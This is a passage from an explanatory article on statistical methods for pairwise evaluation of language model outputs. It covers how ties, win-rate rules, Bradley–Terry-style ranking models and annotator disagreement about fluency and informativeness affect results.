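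LLM judges vary even more in how often they call ties. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used 13,952 comparisons of arguments in which people had called ties 14% to 18% of the time, depending on the aspect they were judging. Mistral-7B, a small language model, called ties up to 92% of the time when prompted to reason step by step. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it instead tended to favour one argument more strongly. Larger models called fewer ties under every prompt.

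Other judges hardly ever recognise a human tie. In *FiRE* (2026), people compared English-to-Chinese translations. When they judged two translations equally fluent, GPT-4o agreed only 2.2% of the time. *FiRE* suggests that models may learn to pick a best option during training and so have trouble accepting two valid translations. That is plausible, but Mistral-7B's behaviour shows that language models don't avoid ties under every prompt.

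### Forced choice or a tie option?

Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowdworkers which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries with 66 pairs of documents each, and collected at least three judgments per pair. Workers had to choose a document in one version of the task, but in the other they could call the documents equivalent, and did so 39% of the time.

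Fleiss' kappa was 0.498 under forced choice and 0.253 with the tie option. Given the overall answer frequencies, these values imply raw agreement of about 75% and 51%. The lower agreement with the tie option does not show that workers were worse at identifying the more relevant document. With that option, one worker can choose a tie while another chooses a document, and plain kappa counts this as a full disagreement.

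Hui and Berberich also tested whether the combined judgments were transitive. If document A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Under forced choice, 96% of triples passed, compared with 75% when workers could call ties. The failures were concentrated in triples with ties:

| Triples of documents | Share that were transitive |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 96% |
| Tie option, no ties in the triple | 98% |
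| Tie option, one tie | 90% |
| Tie option, two or three ties | 32% |

When workers named winners, their choices were equally consistent whether or not they could call a tie. Ties fail the transitivity test because small differences add up. Suppose three documents have relevance scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, and workers call a tie when the difference is below 1. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. This could not happen if "tie" meant "exactly equal".

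The 32% is still higher than chance would produce. If 39% of pairs were ties scattered at random, only about 18% of triples with at least two ties would have three. So the workers' ties contained some information about which documents were similar, but a researcher should not treat tied documents as interchangeable.

An advantage of forced choice is that it counts small leanings. In the example with 1,000 people, the 371 who saw only a slight difference gave X 23 more votes than Y. The disadvantage is that guesses look the same as preferences. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on product testing, warns that when people can't tell two products apart, their choices reflect chance, which biases the results. It proposes testing each person several times in one session to estimate how well they can tell the products apart.

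A tie option lets people say when they see no difference worth reporting, but it can hide small differences that are real. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated 10,000 experiments in which observers chose "no preference" whenever the difference was below a threshold. The analysis split each neutral vote equally between the two sides. The tie option narrowed the confidence intervals but also made the estimated differences too small, so the narrower intervals can give false confidence in the estimates.

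An LLM judge can also produce ties by giving two answers the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 66.5% of comparisons ended in a tie. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly, it called a tie on 3.9%.

The study's reference standard favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores. GPT-5's direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate on these pairs, so it could detect differences that the tied scores had hidden. The direct comparison still allowed ties, so the improvement came from asking the judge to compare the answers rather than from forbidding ties. This result doesn't show that people who deliberately choose "tie" have equally accurate leanings.

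Forced choice suits studies that aim to detect a small average difference and can collect many judgments. A tie option is better for measuring how often users would notice a difference, or for reporting agreement on individual items. Researchers who need both kinds of result can ask annotators to pick a winner and then ask whether the choice was a guess. This records which way annotators lean without presenting slight leanings as firm preferences.

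### Placebo pairs from one model

Language model evaluations could use placebo pairs too. The simplest kind shows the same text twice, but people will often notice that the texts are identical, which is harder to do with potato chips. Such pairs therefore test attention more than they measure how people judge equal systems.

Running one model twice on the same prompt and showing the two outputs as A and B is more informative. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) used such pairs to study LLM judges, with labels that attributed one of a language model's two independent outputs to traditional machine learning. Since both outputs had the same source, a shift in the judges' choices after the labels were added could not reflect a real difference between the two kinds of system.

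Two outputs from one model can differ in quality, so an annotator who prefers one may be right. But neither run should win more often over many prompts. The tie rate on these pairs then shows how often annotators call a tie when the systems really are equal, under the study's own instructions and answer options. Researchers can mix the placebo items with the real ones and compare the results:

| Ties on real pairs, compared with placebo pairs | Votes for X and Y | Agreement on winners | Likely explanation |
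|---|---|---|---|
| About as many | Even | Any | No sign of a difference between the systems |
| Fewer | Even | High | Each system is better on different prompts |
| Fewer | Even | Low | Annotators want different things |
| Fewer | Uneven | High | One system is better on most prompts |

An even vote alone doesn't show which of the first three cases applies. In Matrix A, for example, Ana and Ben call ties on about a quarter of the items. If they called ties on 40% of placebo items, the lower rate on real items would suggest that X and Y differ in ways they can see. A placebo tie rate of a quarter would give no such evidence.

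One weakness of this comparison is that outputs from the same model tend to share a style, so annotators may call more ties on placebo pairs than on equally good outputs from two different models. A lower tie rate on real pairs could then reflect only a difference in style. Models also vary in how much their answers change from one run to the next, so a study should include placebo pairs from both X and Y. As with the chips, it also needs enough of them, because a norm based on 50 placebo items is too uncertain to serve as an exact standard for 200 real ones.

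## How should ties be counted in a win rate or a ranking?

The analyst has to decide how to count ties, whatever annotators mean by them. A tie can count as half a win for each system, be excluded from the calculation, or stay in the total without counting as a win for either system. The same judgments can produce very different win rates depending on the rule.

### Three rules applied to one annotator

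In Matrix A, Ana chose X on 86 items, Y on 66 and a tie on 48.

| Rule | Calculation for X | X's win rate | Y's win rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | (86 + 24) / 200 | 55% | 45% | How often would X win if a coin toss settled each tie? |
| Ties dropped | 86 / 152 | 56.6% | 43.4% | When Ana names a winner, how often is it X? |
| Ties as non-wins | 86 / 200 | 43% | 33% | How often does Ana prefer X outright? |

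Under the third rule, X won more often than Y, 43% to 33%. The two win rates don't add up to 100%, so X's rate should be compared with Y's rather than with 50%. This rule suits a decision in which X has to be noticeably better, for example because it costs more to run.

Cohere uses half credit:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

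Command A scored 50.4% against GPT-4o on 350 general-purpose prompts. With one judgment per prompt and ties counted as half a win, that means three more wins than losses. The win rate would be the same whether annotators called ties on 5 prompts or on 305.

Half credit and dropping ties always put the same system ahead. If $t$ is the tie rate, their distances from 50% are related by

$$\text{half-credit margin} = (1-t) \times \text{margin with ties dropped}$$

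For Ana, this is 0.76 × 6.6, or 5 percentage points. The more ties there are, the further apart the two figures lie.

An annotator's threshold for calling a tie also affects the win rate differently under each rule. When Ben became more cautious and half of his decisive choices turned into ties, X's win rate stayed at 57.3% with ties dropped, but fell from 55.5% to 52.8% with half credit and from 43% to 21.5% with ties as non-wins. Dropping ties therefore makes it easier to compare evaluations whose instructions encourage ties to different degrees, but only if the extra ties are spread evenly across the annotator's choices, as Ben's were. If they fall on the closest items, the remaining choices overstate X's lead.

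### A large win rate from a few items

Suppose annotators prefer X on 16 of 200 items and Y on 4, and call a tie on the other 180. If ties are dropped, X's win rate is 80%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 53%. X wins outright on 8% of items. A split of 16 to 4 would arise by chance about 1% of the time, so X may be better, but a reader who sees only the 80% figure would not know that annotators called a tie on 90% of items.

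*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Five annotators with training or experience in counselling compared the new model's replies with those of EmoDynamiX, an earlier system, on several criteria.

| Criterion | Win | Tie | Loss | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 28.5% | 64.0% | 7.5% | 60.5% | 79% |
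| Suggestions | 64.2% | 21.5% | 14.3% | 75% | 82% |

With ties dropped, the new model seems to lead by almost as much on fluency as on suggestions. The first three columns show that it won outright more than twice as often on suggestions. (The exact figures need some caution, because shares of the 100 dialogues in the test should be whole percentages.)

A report that gives wins, ties and losses separately lets readers apply any of the three rules themselves.

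### Tie rules and small margins on Chatbot Arena

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compares tie rules on pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. A tenth of the pairs had a preference margin below 13.3 percentage points when ties were dropped. That threshold fell to 10.5 points when each tie counted as half a win for both models, and to 9.3 points when every tie counted against whichever model came first in a fixed order.

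The fall from 0.133 to 0.105 is about what the formula above predicts for a tie rate of 21%, the median among closely matched pairs in the same data. Ties are more common where margins are small, so counting a tie as half a win shrinks small margins proportionally more than large ones.

The paper's main table also drops ties and requires at least 200 decisive votes, but it gives a 10th percentile of only 0.082, and the paper does not explain the gap. The vote counts that the appendix derives from the margins are also about a quarter higher than the paper's own formula gives, so the appendix probably comes from a separate calculation. The main analysis has only 34 pairs, so three or four of them determine the 10th percentile. The 95% interval for that percentile, 0.057 to 0.186, includes both values. The comparison between tie rules is more trustworthy than either estimate of the percentile.

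Counting a tie as half a win pulls the win rate towards 50%, but it also reduces the spread of the scores, because half a point lies between a win and a loss. The paper's claim that counting ties makes differences between models harder to detect is therefore misleading for half credit. In Ana's answers, X's lead is about 1.6 standard errors under either rule.

### Should a strong preference count for more?

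Half credit for a tie extends easily to the five-point format. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a system 1 point when the judge finds its output significantly better, 0.75 when better, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 when worse, and 0 when significantly worse. Its benchmark, HypoArena, uses an LLM judge to compare the hypotheses that models propose from incomplete evidence.

Scoring preferences by strength can change which model wins. Suppose annotators find X slightly better on 60 items and Y much better on 40. If the analyst counts slight and strong preferences equally, X wins 60% of comparisons. If a slight win earns 0.75 points and a strong loss earns 0, X scores 60 × 0.75 = 45 out of 100 and Y scores 55.

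Using the full five-point scale did not change the order of the models that Cohere compared. The order is more likely to reverse when one system is usually a little better but occasionally fails badly.

### Ranking many systems with the Bradley–Terry model

Raw win rates are hard to compare when systems face different opponents, because a system can score well simply by meeting weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$:

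$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, X is 1.5 times as strong as Y, and Y is 1.5 times as strong as Z. X is then 2.25 times as strong as Z, so the model predicts that X will beat Z 69% of the time. With many systems, software searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. *DSArena* (2026) builds a leaderboard this way from users' choices between data science analyses, with an extra term for position bias.

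The formula doesn't allow for ties, since the two win probabilities add up to 1. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, explain that Chatbot Arena handled this by counting each tie as half a win for each model. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this a common heuristic and prefers a statistical model that treats a tie as a separate outcome.

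### Two models with ties

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, is based on a threshold. The annotator perceives a difference between the outputs, which varies from item to item around the gap between the systems' log strengths. If the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold $\eta$, the annotator calls a tie. With $\theta = e^{\eta}$, the probabilities are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\theta\pi_j} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\pi_i\pi_j(\theta^2-1)}{(\pi_i+\theta\pi_j)(\theta\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

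A threshold of zero makes $\theta$ equal to 1, which removes ties and gives the Bradley–Terry model. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version in which a tie falls between two cutoffs. The cutoffs need not be equally far from zero, so an annotator may need a smaller difference to choose A than to choose B.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different principle. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, it keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of the two strengths, however many ties there are. Rao and Kupper's model does not. In Davidson's model, wins, ties and losses occur in the proportions

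$$P(i \text{ wins}) : P(\text{tie}) : P(j \text{ wins}) \;=\; \pi_i : \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j} : \pi_j$$

Dividing each term on the right by the sum of all three gives the probabilities. The parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are, and setting it to 0 removes them.

Ana's 86 choices of X, 48 ties and 66 choices of Y are enough to fit Davidson's model to one pair:

1. The ratio of strengths is the ratio of wins to losses, 86/66 = 1.30. Set Y's strength to 1 and X's to 1.30.
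2. The tie parameter is the number of ties divided by the geometric mean of wins and losses, 48/√(86 × 66) = 0.64.
3. The three terms add up to 1.30 + 1 + 0.64 × √1.30 = 3.03. Dividing each term by this sum gives 43% for X, 33% for Y and 24% for a tie.

These are exactly Ana's shares, because two parameters can always fit the results of a single pair. The fit therefore doesn't test the model.

Rao and Kupper's model also fits her answers exactly, but with a strength ratio of 1.24 and $\theta$ = 1.64. The Bradley–Terry model with half credit gives a ratio of 110/90, or 1.22. On the Elo scale that many leaderboards use, X leads by 46 points in Davidson's model, 37 in Rao and Kupper's and 35 with half credit. Rating gaps are therefore not comparable between leaderboards that handle ties differently.

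With only two systems, Davidson's model gives the same strength ratio as dropping the ties, because the tie parameter accounts for all of them. When many systems share one tie parameter, ties affect the strengths because each tie contributes $\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$ to the likelihood, the same as half a win for each system. If every pair is compared equally often, the model therefore ranks systems in the same order as a win rate that counts each tie as half a win. The two rankings can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others, as on arena sites.

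### What the models assume about evenly matched systems

In both models, ties are most common between evenly matched systems and become rarer as one system pulls ahead. This table uses the parameters fitted to Ana's answers:

| X's share of decisive choices | Predicted ties, Rao and Kupper | Predicted ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 24% |
| 75% | 20% | 22% |
| 90% | 12% | 16% |
| 99% | 2% | 6% |

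The statistical models also use one tie parameter for every pair, which makes the strong assumption that all evenly matched pairs tie equally often. Two versions of the same language model may give nearly identical answers and tie on most prompts, while two unrelated models may be evenly matched but answer so differently that annotators nearly always have a preference.

Chatbot Arena votes don't fit this assumption well. When Ameli and colleagues applied the two models, the errors on tie outcomes exceeded 10%. They then let the tie parameter vary between pairs by adding a contribution from each system, and the errors fell by a factor of about 100. Extra parameters make it easier to fit the same data, but an improvement this large suggests that tie rates depend on more than relative strength. Earlier evidence that draws depend on the question also supports this.

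A tie parameter doesn't help when preferences form a cycle. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns that the Bradley–Terry and Davidson models force such preferences onto a single scale, which can distort a ranking. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 60 votes to 40, both models give all three systems the same strength and predict an even split for every pair.

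### Ratings and win rates on one leaderboard

HypoArena gives both a rating from Davidson's model and a win rate for 15 language models and a set of reference hypotheses taken from expert documents. The reference hypotheses (1590.5), Kimi K2.6 (1582.7) and GLM-5.1 (1581.9) rank fourth, fifth and sixth by rating. Their win rates are 57.8%, 58.2% and 59.1%, so ranking the three by win rate reverses their order.

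The win rates appear to count ties as non-wins. They average 42% over the 16 entries, whereas counting each tie as half a win would give an average of 50% if all entries were compared equally often. Different treatment of ties could therefore explain the reversal, although the ratings are also averages over six subject areas.

When Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparisons with another LLM judge, the average win rate fell to 35%. GPT-5.4's win rate fell from 70.7% to 49.1%, but it stayed in third place. Its hypotheses had not changed, and most other entries' win rates fell too, so the drop was probably because the second judge picked a clear winner less often.

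### Combining several annotators

Ties can also come from the way researchers combine votes. Zou and colleagues used the majority answer of their five annotators and recorded a tie when the votes split 2:2:1, which leaves no majority. If two annotators choose X, two choose Y and one calls a tie, the annotators disagree strongly, but the recorded tie makes them look indifferent. Some of the 64% of ties on fluency may be such splits.

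The rule can produce many such ties. Suppose each annotator independently chooses X with 40% probability, Y with 40% and a tie with 20%. The panel's verdict is then a tie 37% of the time, almost twice the individual rate. Cases where two annotators chose X and two chose Y account for 15 of those 37 percentage points.

Sencar and colleagues instead left out prompts on which their three scholars gave three different answers. This avoids recording disagreement as indifference but removes some of the most disputed prompts from the test.

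Majority voting can also enlarge a lead. If 60% of the annotator pool prefers X on each item and nobody calls ties, X wins 60% of individual votes, but 65% of items with panels of three and 68% with panels of five. The last two figures measure how often a panel of that size would choose X, so they shouldn't be compared with win rates based on single votes.

Researchers can instead average the votes on each item or keep every vote. In the table below, a vote for X again scores +1, a tie 0 and a vote for Y −1. The average-score rule gives the item to X if the average is positive and to Y if it is negative. With two annotators, a majority requires both to agree.

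| Rule | Matrix A: X / tie / Y | X's half-credit win rate | Matrix B: X / tie / Y | X's half-credit win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, otherwise a tie | 60 / 98 / 42 | 54.5% | 60 / 98 / 42 | 54.5% |
| Winner by average score | 92 / 40 / 68 | 56% | 70 / 78 / 52 | 54.5% |
| Every vote | 172 / 98 / 130 | 55.3% | 188 / 60 / 152 | 54.5% |

The majority rule gives the same result for Matrix A and Matrix B, although Ana and Ben chose opposite winners on 20 items in Matrix A and 58 in Matrix B. The average-score rule keeps more information, since an item with one vote for X and one tie goes to X. But it still records a tie when one annotator chooses X and the other chooses Y.

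Averaging an LLM judge's verdicts from both presentation orders, as Zhong and colleagues do, can produce the same false ties. If position bias makes the judge pick a different winner in each order, the verdicts average 0.5, just as two genuine ties would. Zhong and colleagues also mark which comparisons had the same winner in both orders, so they can still find these cases.

Keeping every vote is the best default for estimating how often an annotator would prefer X. It doesn't enlarge the lead, and it counts a tie only when an annotator called one. Averaging each item's scores without naming a winner gives the same half-credit win rate if all items have the same number of annotators. If some items have more annotators, averaging within items first keeps those items from counting more than the rest. Votes on the same item are still related, so 400 votes on 200 items are weaker evidence than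 400 votes on 400 items.

Even the totals of all votes don't show whether the votes for X and Y came from the same items, so readers still need the strong disagreement rate.

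## Why do annotators disagree about fluency and informativeness?

Annotators may pick opposite winners because one of them made a mistake, because their tastes differ, or because they understood the question differently. All three happen when annotators judge fluency (roughly, how well a text reads) and informativeness (roughly, how much it tells the reader).

Fluency and informativeness have no standard definitions. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a review of 165 papers in which researchers judged generated text on a total of 204 dimensions of quality. The reviewers reduced these to 71 distinct criteria.

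Some definitions of fluency cover only errors. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) defines it as correct grammar, word choice and spelling. Evaluators for *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) had to accept any grammatical English as natural and value simple English as much as complex English. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* by Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) uses a broader definition, in which a fluent text is natural, smooth and easy to read, as if a native speaker had written it.

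Definitions of informativeness vary even more. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) lists several for texts based on a source, such as summaries. One measures how much of the required information the text contains, another whether it covers the whole source, and a third only whether it is informative. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022), a text with the top score is very informative but also novel, diverse and enjoyable to read.

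### Two good answers to one question

In this invented example, a user asks, "Do I need to soak lentils before cooking them?"

- **X:** "No. Rinse them and simmer until soft, usually 20 to 30 minutes."
- **Y:** "No, soaking is optional. Lentils are smaller than most dried beans, so they cook in about 20 to 30 minutes without it. Red lentils fall apart as they soften, which suits soup, while green and brown ones hold their shape and work well in salads. Rinse them first and pick out any small stones."

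Ana cooks lentils every week. She finds X more informative because it gives her the answer at once, and she already knows everything else in Y. Ben has never cooked lentils, and he finds Y more informative because it helps him decide which kind to buy.

Neither Ana nor Ben wrote the question, so they also have to guess what the user needs. Ana may imagine someone with a pan already on the stove, while Ben may imagine someone planning a shopping trip, so they could disagree even if they knew equally little about lentils.

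The preferred response can depend on the definition of informativeness. X and Y tie if "required information" means only what the user asked for, but Y wins if coverage or novelty counts. An annotator who sees only the word "informative" has to pick one of these meanings, perhaps without noticing.

Both answers are grammatical, so they also tie on fluency if annotators count only errors. Under the broader definition, Ana may like X's short sentences while Ben finds them abrupt. But if X read "Rinse them and simmers until soft", nearly every careful reader would mark it down.

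The subject of the question probably matters too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but only 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The paper attributes this to claims about law and science being easier to verify. Another possibility is that the paired reports on those subjects differed more in quality.

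### Rules and taste in fluency

Samuel and colleagues tested language models in Norwegian, and their annotation guidelines mix rules with matters of taste. Annotators can look up the rules, such as that adjectives must agree with nouns and that "kaffekopp" (coffee cup) is one word. The guidelines also list stilted phrasing, abrupt transitions and expressions that sound like translated English, such as "gjøre en forskjell" (make a difference). Annotators need a good sense of the language to recognise these.

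Five native speakers compared 300 pairs of responses after studying the guidelines, practising on 10 examples and discussing their disagreements in a seminar. Excluding ties, they matched the consensus 83.2% of the time. If the consensus was the majority of five decisive votes, two random annotators would have agreed on only 66% to 75% of items. Samuel and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign of how subjective fluency is. That seems fair given the training, but each annotator spent 15 to 20 hours on the task, so fatigue may explain some of the disagreement.

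Agreement on fluency also depends on how many errors there are to find. In *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020) had annotators use a slider to rate how closely sentences resembled a native speaker's English. In a pilot study of older, weaker systems, the average correlation between annotators was 0.78. In the main study, where most of the systems were much better, the average was 0.51, and correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.83. Most of the annotators in the main study were new, which may explain part of the drop, but we would also expect a drop if people agree about broken sentences and differ about the rest.

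Ungrammatical sentences have since become rare, at least in English. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that fewer than 1% of outputs contained grammar or spelling mistakes. When two current models both write correct English, annotators who are asked about fluency are mostly judging style.

Two readers may notice the same difference in style and still disagree about which version they like. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 for form and only 0.45 for meaning, so people don't necessarily find style harder to perceive than content.

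### What people disagree about in real comparisons

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes of disagreement in two datasets made up mostly of real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators, a mix of experts and crowdworkers, compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could rate either response as slightly or significantly better, or choose a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers converted these scores into preferences, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

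An item counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. At least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref items and 15% of HelpSteer2 items.

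The share of items on which annotators disagree depends on how many people judge each one. Suppose 80% of the annotator pool prefers response X on every item and nobody declares a tie. Two annotators would then choose opposite winners on 32% of items, but a panel of four would not be unanimous on 59%. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out items with high disagreement, so agreement calculated from it will be too high.

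The researchers listed the causes of disagreement they found in 100 diverging items from each dataset. Three of them then labelled the causes in 50 more items from each. An item could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
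| Unclear task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | Whether there is an error and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to refuse a risky request | 16% | 0% |
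| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should have attempted the task | 4% | 4% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 53 words and another of 356. Complexity also affects informativeness, because a physicist and a beginner learn different amounts from a technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat.

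### Is it taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites their study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. The table doesn't support that figure, because its error category covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, and no category covers annotators who misread an answer, clicked the wrong button or hurried.

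The researchers also assigned the causes themselves by reading the items. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short answer, the item would look like a disagreement about length. The frequencies of these causes would be more informative if compared with the same figures for items on which annotators agreed. If the responses in those items differed just as much in length, length would explain little of the disagreement.

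The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. If the frequencies come from the 50 labelled items, the 38% for verbosity has a 95% interval of about 26% to 52%.

The taxonomy shows that disputed items usually contain something annotators could reasonably disagree about, but it can't establish how often this was why they disagreed.

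### Can annotators judge one criterion at a time?

Evaluators often ask about fluency and informativeness separately, but an annotator's overall impression may affect both answers, which is usually called a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by having crowdworkers mark whether outputs contained any of ten types of error. Some pairs included a decoy, a response from the same model to a different prompt.

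A decoy is off topic, so it should do worse on relevance. But it should do no worse on self-contradiction or on factual accuracy, which annotators were told to judge independently of the prompt. Annotators marked decoys down on both, though not on repetition, refusal or formatting. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick opinion of a response and then expect it to contain other errors.

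Tone also affected judgments of content. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in responses with an assertive tone than in cautious ones.

Training may help annotators judge criteria separately. The annotators in the study by Manning and colleagues had experience analysing sentence meaning, and they rated each sentence for fluency and for how accurately it expressed a given meaning. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.58, which suggests that the annotators were at least partly judging different things.

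A halo effect can raise agreement on fluency for reasons unrelated to fluency. If Ana and Ben both call Y more fluent because they find it more useful, they agree, but their agreement is weak evidence of how well Y reads.

### Low agreement with an even result

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) compared GPT-2, an early language model, with a version that also looks up similar passages before predicting each word. Three English teachers and editors judged 45 pairs of texts, each continuing a Wikipedia passage. They had to choose one text from each pair, considering grammar, fluency, consistency and logic together, but could mark the choice as hard.

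The three annotators preferred plain GPT-2 51% of the time and the version with retrieval 49%. They all agreed on 17 of the 45 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.17. Coin tosses would produce about 11 unanimous pairs on average, and 17 or more about 4% of the time, so the annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance. They marked 37% of their choices as hard, with individual rates of 22%, 42% and 47%.

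An even vote with low agreement could mean that the annotators saw no difference and guessed, or that they saw differences and weighed them differently. Their written explanations suggest that the texts did differ. Both systems made glaring errors at similar rates. In one GPT-2 text, for example, a person born in 1584 was still alive in 1742. When both texts have serious flaws, the choice may depend on which flaw an annotator notices first or minds more. The annotators also had to combine four criteria into one answer, and nothing ensured that they all weighted the criteria the same way.

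With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for GPT-2's share of the vote runs from about 41% to 61%, so the even split doesn't show that the two systems are equally good.

### Asking the same person again

Having annotators judge the same pair more than once can help separate random error from differences in taste. Annotators who guess will often change their answers, while those with stable preferences should usually repeat them.

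In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A language model wrote one answer in each pair with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their first choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
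|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

About 18% of all answers in the study were ties, and the rest were split fairly evenly between the two responses. If the participants' second answers had been unrelated to their first, about 41% of their preferences would therefore have stayed the same. The participants were much more consistent than that, but nearly a third of their preferences still changed to a tie or to the other response.

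Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, which we would expect if slight preferences are closer to guesses. But the difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points.

The disagreement that reflects lasting differences between people is the rate at which annotators contradict each other minus the rate at which they contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't provide this comparison because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

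*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar comparison for translation. Professional translators scored translations from 0 to 100. With an established scoring method, two scores by the same person for the same translation differed by 5.9 points on average, while scores by different people differed by 15.9. Most of the disagreement was between people, although some of it may reflect differences in strictness rather than preference.

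Annotators who are each consistent may also disagree because they interpret the criterion differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. To detect this, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the criterion or test whether groups of annotators apply it differently. If readers want different things, a developer might tailor answers to them, but if annotators understood the question differently, the evaluator should rewrite it.

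Ghafouri and colleagues also describe preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. An annotator might prefer X in 75% of contexts and Y in the rest. They regard this as a weak preference that still carries some information, unlike an answer from someone who has no view. They accept that many comparisons between outputs that clearly differ in quality probably measure stable preferences.

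### Does comparing outputs raise agreement?

Evaluators often choose pairwise comparison over ratings because they expect more agreement. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, tested this on three kinds of text. Some people scored single texts, while others used a slider to show which of two texts they preferred and how strongly. The table gives Kendall's W, which is 1 when evaluators rank the systems identically and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

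| Texts | Clarity, rated | Clarity, compared | Fluency, rated | Fluency, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people in Wikipedia articles | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Comparing texts raised agreement on clarity every time but made almost no difference to agreement on fluency. Perhaps readers already have a standard for good English, whereas a second text helps them see how clear the first could have been. These figures measure agreement on the order of the systems, not how often evaluators agreed on a single pair.

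Translation studies also show modest gains. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each text in three formats:

| Format | Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese to English | Krippendorff's alpha, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
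| Choose between two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Agreement rose substantially only when translators both compared translations and marked errors, and only for German. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them side by side were much more likely to mark it in both. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing without marking errors produced less agreement because translators had to weigh accuracy against style in their heads. All the agreement values are low partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

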